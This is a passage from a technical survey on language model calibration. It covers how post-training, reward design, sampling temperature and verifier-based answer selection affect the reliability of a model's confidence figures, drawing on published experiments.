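According to the theory, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but preference training, reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought (writing out reasoning before answering) can each break that calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their question sets were math problems and two were factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the math problems, after a chain of thought.

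Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters, not agreement between free-form answers. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

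Chain-of-thought made even base models miscalibrated, and on grade-school math they were unexpectedly underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong answers, agreement confidence is 60%, even though a system that returns the most common answer will be right. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

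Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of final answers directly from a grade-school math question. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The chain-of-thought versions had large prediction gaps and large calibration errors, and so did the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is only a correlation across 15 points, from one model family and one set of questions. But it is better evidence for the mechanism than the main experiments, whose results a different theory might have predicted equally well.

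Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where a model that imitates human writing would confidently repeat the mistake. The theory also covers only the probabilities of answers, not what a model writes about its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.54, the latter barely better than chance.

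### How much calibration does post-training cost?

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and its scores serve as rewards. The resulting assistants appeared very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed this on three sets of questions. GPT-4 showed the same deterioration in 2023. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not after.

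In these comparisons, the assistant has different weights from the base model and also receives its questions in a chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of these two differences by also running post-trained models without the chat format. They tested six open models on MMLU, and the table gives the ECE of the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters.

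| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and a further 1.1 with the chat format. The larger model in each family lost less calibration than the smaller one, but the families differ so much that size alone explains little. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated ECE over all four options of each question, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of studies that score only the top answer.

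When the models were asked for their confidence, using P(True), stated percentages or phrases from "very low" to "very high", the post-trained version was still worse calibrated than the base model in all 18 combinations of model and method. Stated percentages from the post-trained models in chat format had an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71. Tian and colleagues had found in 2023 that RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option in turn, including wrong ones that a model would never have chosen. But a system that uses stated confidence to check candidate answers does much the same thing.

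If a single temperature can correct much of the miscalibration, post-training has probably changed the scale of the model's confidence more than it has destroyed the information in it. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. On questions where both versions chose the same answer, their predictions were similar at every layer, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. On questions where they disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

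Luo and colleagues then fitted a single temperature for the post-trained model, using the base model as a reference instead of an answer key. This reduced Llama's ECE on multiple-choice questions from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 1.5% for a temperature fitted with the correct answers. For Gemma 3 27B, ECE fell from 23.8% to 5.2%. The method requires the weights of both versions, so only the developer could apply it to a closed model.

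### More confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat format also affects how confident models are in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. Models were more confident when it appeared in the assistant's message, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

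Exactly one option in each MMLU question is right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model tested, was also more confident in answers that appeared as its own, by 8, 11 and 22 points.

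Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so the model had not written most of these answers. The effect they call an ownership bias therefore concerns how the conversation labels an answer, regardless of who produced it. The percentage prompts also used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which could account for some of the difference. The pattern held on math problems and on an open-ended version of MMLU, so it doesn't depend on listing the options.

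System builders can reduce a model's overconfidence by putting a draft answer in a user message before asking the model to judge it. This is free and works through an interface that returns only text. Some overconfidence remains, as the totals above 100% show.

### Which stage of post-training does the harm?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. They trained LLaMA-7B on two sets of example answers, Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured the calibration of its token probabilities on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia sentences and on MMLU. Calibration worsened as the model trained on the same examples again, and it worsened more with the Alpaca answers, which were more alike. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca model did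 not make calibration significantly worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They compared the Mistral 7B base model, an instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their theory suggests this is because instruction tuning minimizes the same log loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

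Two choices in the experimental setup weaken Zhu and colleagues' result for RLHF. To save computation, they ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their instruction-tuning experiments show that LoRA limits damage to calibration. They also started from a model that instruction tuning had already made overconfident, so there was less calibration left for RLHF to damage.

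Their finding about instruction tuning has held up better. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models on a newer set of example answers and found that instruction tuning alone worsened calibration on MMLU. Normally the training target is 100% for the token in the example and 0% for every other token. Label smoothing takes a small share $\beta$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary, so the target for the example's token becomes

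$$1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

Penalizing extreme confidence reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, though the improvement was smaller for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion.

The theory of base models doesn't rule out this kind of harm. Log loss encourages calibration on the training text, but a few thousand example answers are a poor sample of what users might ask. Repeated passes over those answers also recreate the conditions that made image classifiers overconfident. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measured confidence by token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured it by agreement between whole answers, which may explain part of the disagreement. None of the three studies varied both stages while using both measures, and the DPO result comes from one family of models. Most likely, both stages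 can harm calibration, and the amount of harm from instruction tuning depends on the data and the number of passes.

### Why rewards for correct answers cause overconfidence

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, are trained mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

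Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, so its agreement confidence of 60% in A is calibrated. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that samples answers with these probabilities earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always answers A earns 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model toward always answering A, which would raise its agreement confidence to 100% even though A is right only 60% of the time. Preference training has much the same effect whenever one kind of answer reliably earns the highest score.

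*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the related claim that the best policy under such a reward must put all its probability on a single correct response. This isn't quite right, because a mixture of correct responses earns just as much, but the reward gives the model no reason to keep the mixture. In their experiment, ordinary training on math problems raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On problems from AIME, a hard math competition, the part of its ECE that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model had become more accurate.

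### Rewards for calibration

A developer can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues train a model to give an answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence $q$, and then they subtract the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating $q = p$, which gives $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27.

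Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with log loss could also make a wrong answer score higher than an uncertain one. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would score 0.

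Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. The table compares the base model, the model trained with a reward for correct answers only, that same model paired with a second model that predicts whether each answer is right, and the model trained with the calibration reward. Every row except the third uses the confidence the model states.

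| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

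Under the correctness reward, the model evidently learned to claim near certainty about everything, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because more of its answers were right. A model that was right 63% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of exactly 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. On the other sets, subtracting the accuracy of 53.9% from 100% also gives the measured ECE of 0.46.

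The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, an ECE of 0.21 is still high, though about half that of the base model. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model with ordinary training reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

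Ma and colleagues found a greater loss of accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-8B on math with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration improved, but accuracy was noticeably lower than with ordinary training. They attribute this to conflicting updates. In a model whose more confident responses tend to be right, making right responses more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering it. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible model under the reward, not the path training takes toward it.

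To fix this, they give the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, so that each reward changes only its own tokens. They train the confidence partly on whether the answer was right and partly on the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem, so the target mixes response and capability calibration. On five sets of math problems, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for Qwen3-8B before training. Accuracy was 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' combined reward.

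Other recent papers also report that accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports this for math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a training signal that concentrates on responses whose confidence doesn't match their correctness. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written percentage with the relative probability of two reserved tokens. Training can adjust that probability directly, whereas it has to adjust a written percentage indirectly, by sampling one and computing its reward. On math and code, this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared.

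Training with a calibration reward is also harder if the model starts out stating nearly the same high confidence every time. It then rarely samples a low figure, so it rarely receives the higher reward that a low figure would sometimes bring. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model to state a wider range of confidences, with targets taken from its own sampled answers. This warm-up improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks and with several calibration rewards.

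## Does calibration survive a change of sampling temperature?

Post-training fixes a model's weights, but the operator of a system can still change how the model samples tokens, mainly by setting the temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't affect the model's knowledge, but it changes how often the model gives each answer, and therefore changes agreement confidence. Stated confidence hardly changes over the temperatures operators normally use. Whether calibration survives therefore depends largely on which confidence figure the system reports.

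### One formula with two uses

Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function divides the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ by a temperature $T$ and turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \cdots + e^{z_V/T}}$$

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, while lower temperatures sharpen it and higher ones flatten it. As $T$ approaches 0, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

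Temperature scaling, a method for correcting miscalibrated models, uses the same formula as sampling temperature. It changes only the confidence attached to an answer, whereas sampling temperature affects which words the model chooses.

Suppose a model answers a one-word question with A 70% of the time and B 30%. Over many such questions, A is right 70% of the time and B is right otherwise. Agreement confidence in A is then 70%, which is calibrated. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, A's share of the samples rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%.

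| Sampling temperature | Share of samples that say A | How often A is right | Accuracy of a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 70% | 64% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 54% |

Agreement confidence is 14 points too high at a temperature of 0.5 and 10 points too low at 2, although the model is unchanged. Single samples become more accurate as the temperature falls, because the model gives its likelier answer more often. An operator who lowers the temperature to improve accuracy can therefore make agreement confidence too high without noticing.

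Temperature scaling requires questions with known answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) used Guo and colleagues' procedure to find the temperature that minimized ECE for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions. That temperature was 3.3, which lowers a confidence of 99% to about 80%. The temperature of 2.5 that largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models was the same kind of adjustment.

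Temperature scaling doesn't change the chosen answer, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, it also preserves the ranking of confidence across questions, so AUROC stays the same too. With more options, the ranking can change. For example, suppose the top answer to one question has 60% and two other answers have 20% each, while the top answer to a second question has 58% and the only other answer has 42%. At a temperature of 2, the first top answer falls to 46% and the second to 54%, which reverses their order.

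A temperature fitted to one confidence signal doesn't carry over to another. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) fitted a separate temperature for each model and each way of extracting confidence, because the methods gave values on different scales. Rescaling can also fail entirely. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found models that put nearly all their probability on a single token, whether or not it was right. The remaining differences between logits were mostly noise, so rescaling them could not recover useful confidence.

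A temperature that corrects a model's confidence well can work very badly for sampling. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Gemma 3 12B, for random numbers at various sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time.

### Lower temperatures can change the favourite answer

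The A and B example gave each answer a single token. Real answers have several wordings, and temperature acts on tokens, not on meanings.

Suppose a model can write answer X in three ways, each starting with a different token that has a probability of 0.2. It can write answer Y in only one way, starting with a token that has a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, X leads with 60%. At 0.5, X's share is

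$$\frac{3 \times 0.2^2}{3 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 43\%.$$

Greedy decoding always gives Y, so lowering the temperature has changed which answer is most likely, rather than making the original one more likely.

Now suppose the three wordings of X share their first token and split only at the second. The shared token has a probability of 0.6, and each complete wording still has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, X's share is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, and greedy decoding gives X. The complete texts have the same probabilities in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the wordings branch at different points.

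If we could sharpen complete texts instead of individual tokens, X would get 43% in both cases. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling doesn't, in general, sharpen complete texts. Low temperatures favour tokens that lead to many unlikely continuations, while sharpening complete texts favours tokens that lead to a few likely ones. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with the token whose continuation is more uncertain have a total probability of 31% at a temperature of 0.5. Sharpening complete answers to the same degree gives them only 21%.

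In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, the adjustments that matter for calibration raise or lower the probability of every wording of an answer together. Changing the temperature doesn't do this, because it doesn't group texts by meaning, so there is little reason to expect a base model's answers to stay calibrated when the temperature changes.

The same effect may help explain a result about majority voting, where a system samples many answers and returns the most common one. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that single answers became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the majority answer became more accurate if there were enough samples. The best temperature for voting was often near 1. If X is the right answer in the example above, majority voting returns it at temperature 1 but not at 0.5.

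### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many systems also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both drop the rest and rescale the remaining probabilities, to keep the model from occasionally drawing a very unlikely token and producing nonsense.

Truncation can distort agreement in the same way as a low temperature. In the version of the example where X has three first tokens, a top-p of 0.75 keeps Y and two of X's tokens, so X falls from 60% to 50%. A top-p of 0.5 keeps Y and one of X's tokens, so X falls to 33%.

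Developers recommend different combinations of these settings, and Yang and colleagues followed the recommendations in their main experiments. They sampled gpt-oss-20b at a temperature of 1 without truncation, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and Qwen3-8B at 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8. When a question has two possible one-token answers and the temperature is applied first, the Qwen settings can make every sample agree. If the likelier answer starts above about 72.5%, the temperature raises it past 80%, and top-p then removes the other answer. Agreement of 100% could therefore come from an original probability of 73% or 99%, and no later correction based on agreement alone can distinguish the two. The gpt-oss-20b settings would leave 73% unchanged. Comparing the agreement confidence of two models at their recommended settings is therefore partly a comparison of the settings.

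### Which confidence figures move in practice?

The most direct evidence comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which measured a model's stated confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers on the same forecasting questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Up to about 1.6, accuracy stayed at about 37% and mean stated confidence at about 50%. Agreement fell steadily, from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest, as the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Above 1.6, the model began to produce malformed outputs, and accuracy dropped to 33%.

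The model's stated confidence was too high at every temperature, with an ECE between 0.11 and 0.15, so its miscalibration persisted. Agreement, however, fell by more than half. The 37% is the accuracy of individual answers. The most common answer may be right somewhat more often, but its accuracy would have to fall by the same proportion to match the drop in agreement.

An operator could therefore choose a sampling temperature that makes agreement look calibrated. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes such a method for numerical estimates. The operator samples many answers at each of several temperatures, forms intervals from them, and picks the temperature at which the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. The paper did not test this method because the method needs so many samples. Unlike temperature scaling, it would also change the answers themselves.

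Yang and colleagues concluded, more reassuringly, that capability calibration is stable across temperatures. This kind of calibration compares confidence with a model's expected accuracy on each question. The team tested three models on trivia, grade-school math and MMLU, at each model's recommended temperature and at half and a quarter of it. Average expected accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of its value at the recommended temperature.

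Expected accuracy on individual questions changed more than the averages suggest. For gpt-oss-20b on trivia, the mean squared difference in expected accuracy between temperatures of 1 and 0.25 was 0.021, equivalent to a change of about 14 percentage points per question. Some of that is sampling noise, but lowering the temperature would also produce such changes, by raising accuracy where the model's most likely answer is right and reducing it where that answer is wrong. The rises and falls nearly cancelled out in the average.

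Yang and colleagues retested confidence estimates from probes, stated percentages and the probability of "Yes" when they asked a model whether it could answer. The Brier scores and ranking of these estimates mostly changed little. The main exception was gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on trivia, whose Brier score worsened from 0.120 to 0.186 as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25. The comparison did not include agreement or temperatures above the recommended one. The results therefore don't conflict with the forecasting experiment, and they don't support reusing an agreement threshold at a different temperature.

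Temperature also affects discrimination. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew six answers per question from GPT-3.5 and used the spread of the answers to predict whether the model was right. They call the AUROC of these predictions "calibration". They found that temperature changes that improved AUROC also reduced accuracy. Some trade-off is unavoidable at temperatures near zero, because all six answers agree on every question and their spread cannot predict which answers are right.

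On TriviaQA, at a temperature of 1, asking six paraphrases of a question once each, instead of one version six times, raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85 without lowering accuracy. Adjusting the temperature only changes the distribution of answers to one wording, whereas paraphrasing can reveal that the model's answer depended on the wording. For a system that can draw six samples per question, paraphrasing is probably a better use of them than adjusting the temperature.

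### Long texts and requests for randomness

Two other lines of work use "calibration" for properties that don't involve right and wrong answers. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy with its log loss. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over text the model generates, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns, and log loss is the same average over human-written text. The model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal, meaning that its own text is, on average, as unpredictable under its probabilities as human text.

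In one study, base models with up to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the log loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly along the human texts, but entropy per token kept rising along the generated ones. The proposed explanation is that a model occasionally draws a rare token, which leads the text off course, and then has to continue from its own mistake. Larger models did only slightly better on prose. At the rate of improvement measured on prose, reducing the mismatch between entropy and log loss tenfold would take roughly ten billion times as much training data.

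Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised log loss, because a sharpened model gives too little probability to the less common things people write. Instruction tuning had the same two effects. A base model that is well calibrated on short answers, where errors have little time to build up, may therefore still be miscalibrated on long outputs at a temperature of 1.

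Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle become entropy-calibrated without increasing its log loss. The procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after it would be. It is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. Sharpening the distribution over complete texts would also work in theory, but would require a sum over every possible text.

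Baldelli and colleagues studied whether a model can follow a distribution the user requests. A typical prompt asks for one random number from a Poisson distribution with a given mean, and the model passes if its answers over many separate requests have the right frequencies. They tested 12 models, most of them instruction-tuned. They varied the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 5 and measured the average distance between the samples and the target, relative to the width of the target's central 90%.

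For Qwen3-14B, this error fell from 0.246 at a temperature of 1 to 0.209 at 3, by which point most outputs were invalid. Fine-tuning on other distributions reduced it to 0.097 or 0.116, depending on the training method, with almost no invalid outputs. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight, 10 of the 12 models did worse than both of their fine-tuned versions. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the next tokens, so it can't make a number the model rarely produces more likely than one it produces often.

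After one version of the fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a sample of 100 grade-school math problems fell from 62% to 2%, possibly because the training used short answers without reasoning. Qwen3-14B showed no such loss.

### When the developer controls the settings

Many users of commercial models can no longer make these choices because of the limits on temperature and token probabilities described in the first section. Where an interface rejects low temperatures, an operator at least can't use them to make the model's answers agree more often and then mistake the extra agreement for knowledge.

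Temperature scaling remains possible without access to logits. For a yes-or-no judgment such as "this answer is right", an operator can convert any reported confidence $c$ to log-odds, divide by a fitted $T$ and convert back:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

This works for stated confidence and for agreement, but doesn't change figures of exactly 0% or 100%. For agreement, the fitted $T$ is valid only for the sampling temperature and truncation the operator used to collect the samples, so changing either requires a new fit.

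## What happens to confidence when a system picks among several answers?

Many systems generate several drafts of an answer and show the user only one. Some run each draft through a verifier (a test, program or model that checks whether an answer is acceptable) and return one that passes. Others use best-of-$n$, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts under some scoring rule, or majority voting, which returns the most common answer.

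Picking one answer from several drafts can make a system's reported confidence too low or too high. The chosen answer is usually better than a typical draft, so a confidence figure that was right for a typical draft is too low for the chosen one. But if the system reports the score it used to choose the answer, that figure is likely to be too high, because a draft can get the top score either by being good or by being overrated by chance.

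### Keeping drafts that pass a check

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a certain question correctly on each draft, and a perfect verifier checks eight drafts. By the pass@k formula given earlier, the chance that the system finds a right answer is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%.$$

The model's 30% is correct for a single draft but far too low for the system. The system's 94% applies only before the check. After the check, the correct figure is 100% if a draft has passed and 0% if none has.

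The calculation also requires the 30% to be the chance of success on this particular question, not an average over many questions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves a set of competition math problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The figure calculated from the model's actual success rates on the individual problems is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

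Most verifiers make mistakes. If a draft has a chance $p$ of being right, and the verifier passes a share $\tau$ of right drafts and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Iyengar proves that when a system picks at random among the drafts that pass, its success rate after $N$ drafts is the fraction of passing drafts that are correct times the chance that at least one draft passes. Sampling more drafts raises only the chance that at least one passes.

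Passing a verifier's check doesn't correspond to any one level of confidence, because the chance that an accepted answer is right also depends on how often the system's drafts are right. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. If each draft has a 30% chance of being right, an accepted answer is right 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14), or 68%, of the time. If each draft has a 2% chance, an accepted answer is right only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.196), or 9%, of the time, however long the system samples.

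On a single question, the chance that an accepted draft is right doesn't depend on how many drafts failed before it, but across a mix of easy and hard questions it does. If each draft has a 30% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 2% chance on the other half, a first draft that passes is right 49% of the time. If seven drafts fail and the eighth passes, the question is probably a hard one, and the eighth draft is right only 19% of the time. A system that gave every accepted answer the same confidence would be most overconfident on the questions that took the most drafts.

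Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They sampled programs until one passed the standard tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and then ran the accepted program on a much larger test suite. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even if computation was free. Accepted programs from weaker models were also wrong more often. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they sampled.

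On the same tasks, Iyengar reports that the verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the opposite trend in Stroebl and colleagues' results because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model writes few wrong programs, but those it writes are harder to catch. If a model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weaker model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 31% of its accepted programs are wrong. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

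A checker's small error rate matters more as the number of answers grows. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school math problems from a one-billion-parameter model. Hou then selected among them using an exact checker, with some of its verdicts reversed at random.

| How the system chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 20.9% |
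| Majority vote over 32 | 45.5% |
| Exact checker over 32 | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% reversed | 21.1% |

When all 32 answers to a problem are wrong, a checker that errs 10% of the time still passes at least one of them 97% of the time. Random errors would average out over repeated checks of the same answer, but a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and other judges often share them. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one left the share of accepted answers that were right at about 72%, averaged over problems and assuming unlimited drafts. On the science questions of GPQA, the same change raised that share from 57% to 64%. Approval from several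 judges should therefore add more confidence on some kinds of question than on others.

### Returning the draft with the highest score

Many scoring rules give a number instead of a pass or fail. A rule only has to rank the draft answers to a question correctly to choose well among them. A judge that scores every draft ten points too high picks the same draft as an accurate judge, but the confidence it reports is too high. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) makes the general point that errors shared by all candidates cancel out of the comparisons that decide the winner.

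A judge can also be calibrated without helping the system choose. If it gives every draft the model's true success rate on the question, it is calibrated, but its scores are all tied, so the system has to pick at random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes four drafts with an average quality of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If a judge gives all four the top score, the draft the system picks has a quality of about 0.74 on average.

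A confidence signal can help predict which questions a model will answer correctly without helping a system choose among several answers to the same question. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far the log-probability of the chosen option letter exceeded that of the runner-up. Across all questions, large margins were 5.9 percentage points more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2.

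Better calibration may do little to help a system choose among answers. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own agreement confidence without repeated sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered ECE on a set of object-counting questions from 27.9% to 9.7%. They then let a system stop sampling once a draft's confidence reached a threshold. With a budget of 16 drafts per question, accuracy was 76.8% whether the system used the new confidence scores or those of the untrained model. For a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the new scores raised accuracy on these questions from 64.8% to 70.8%.

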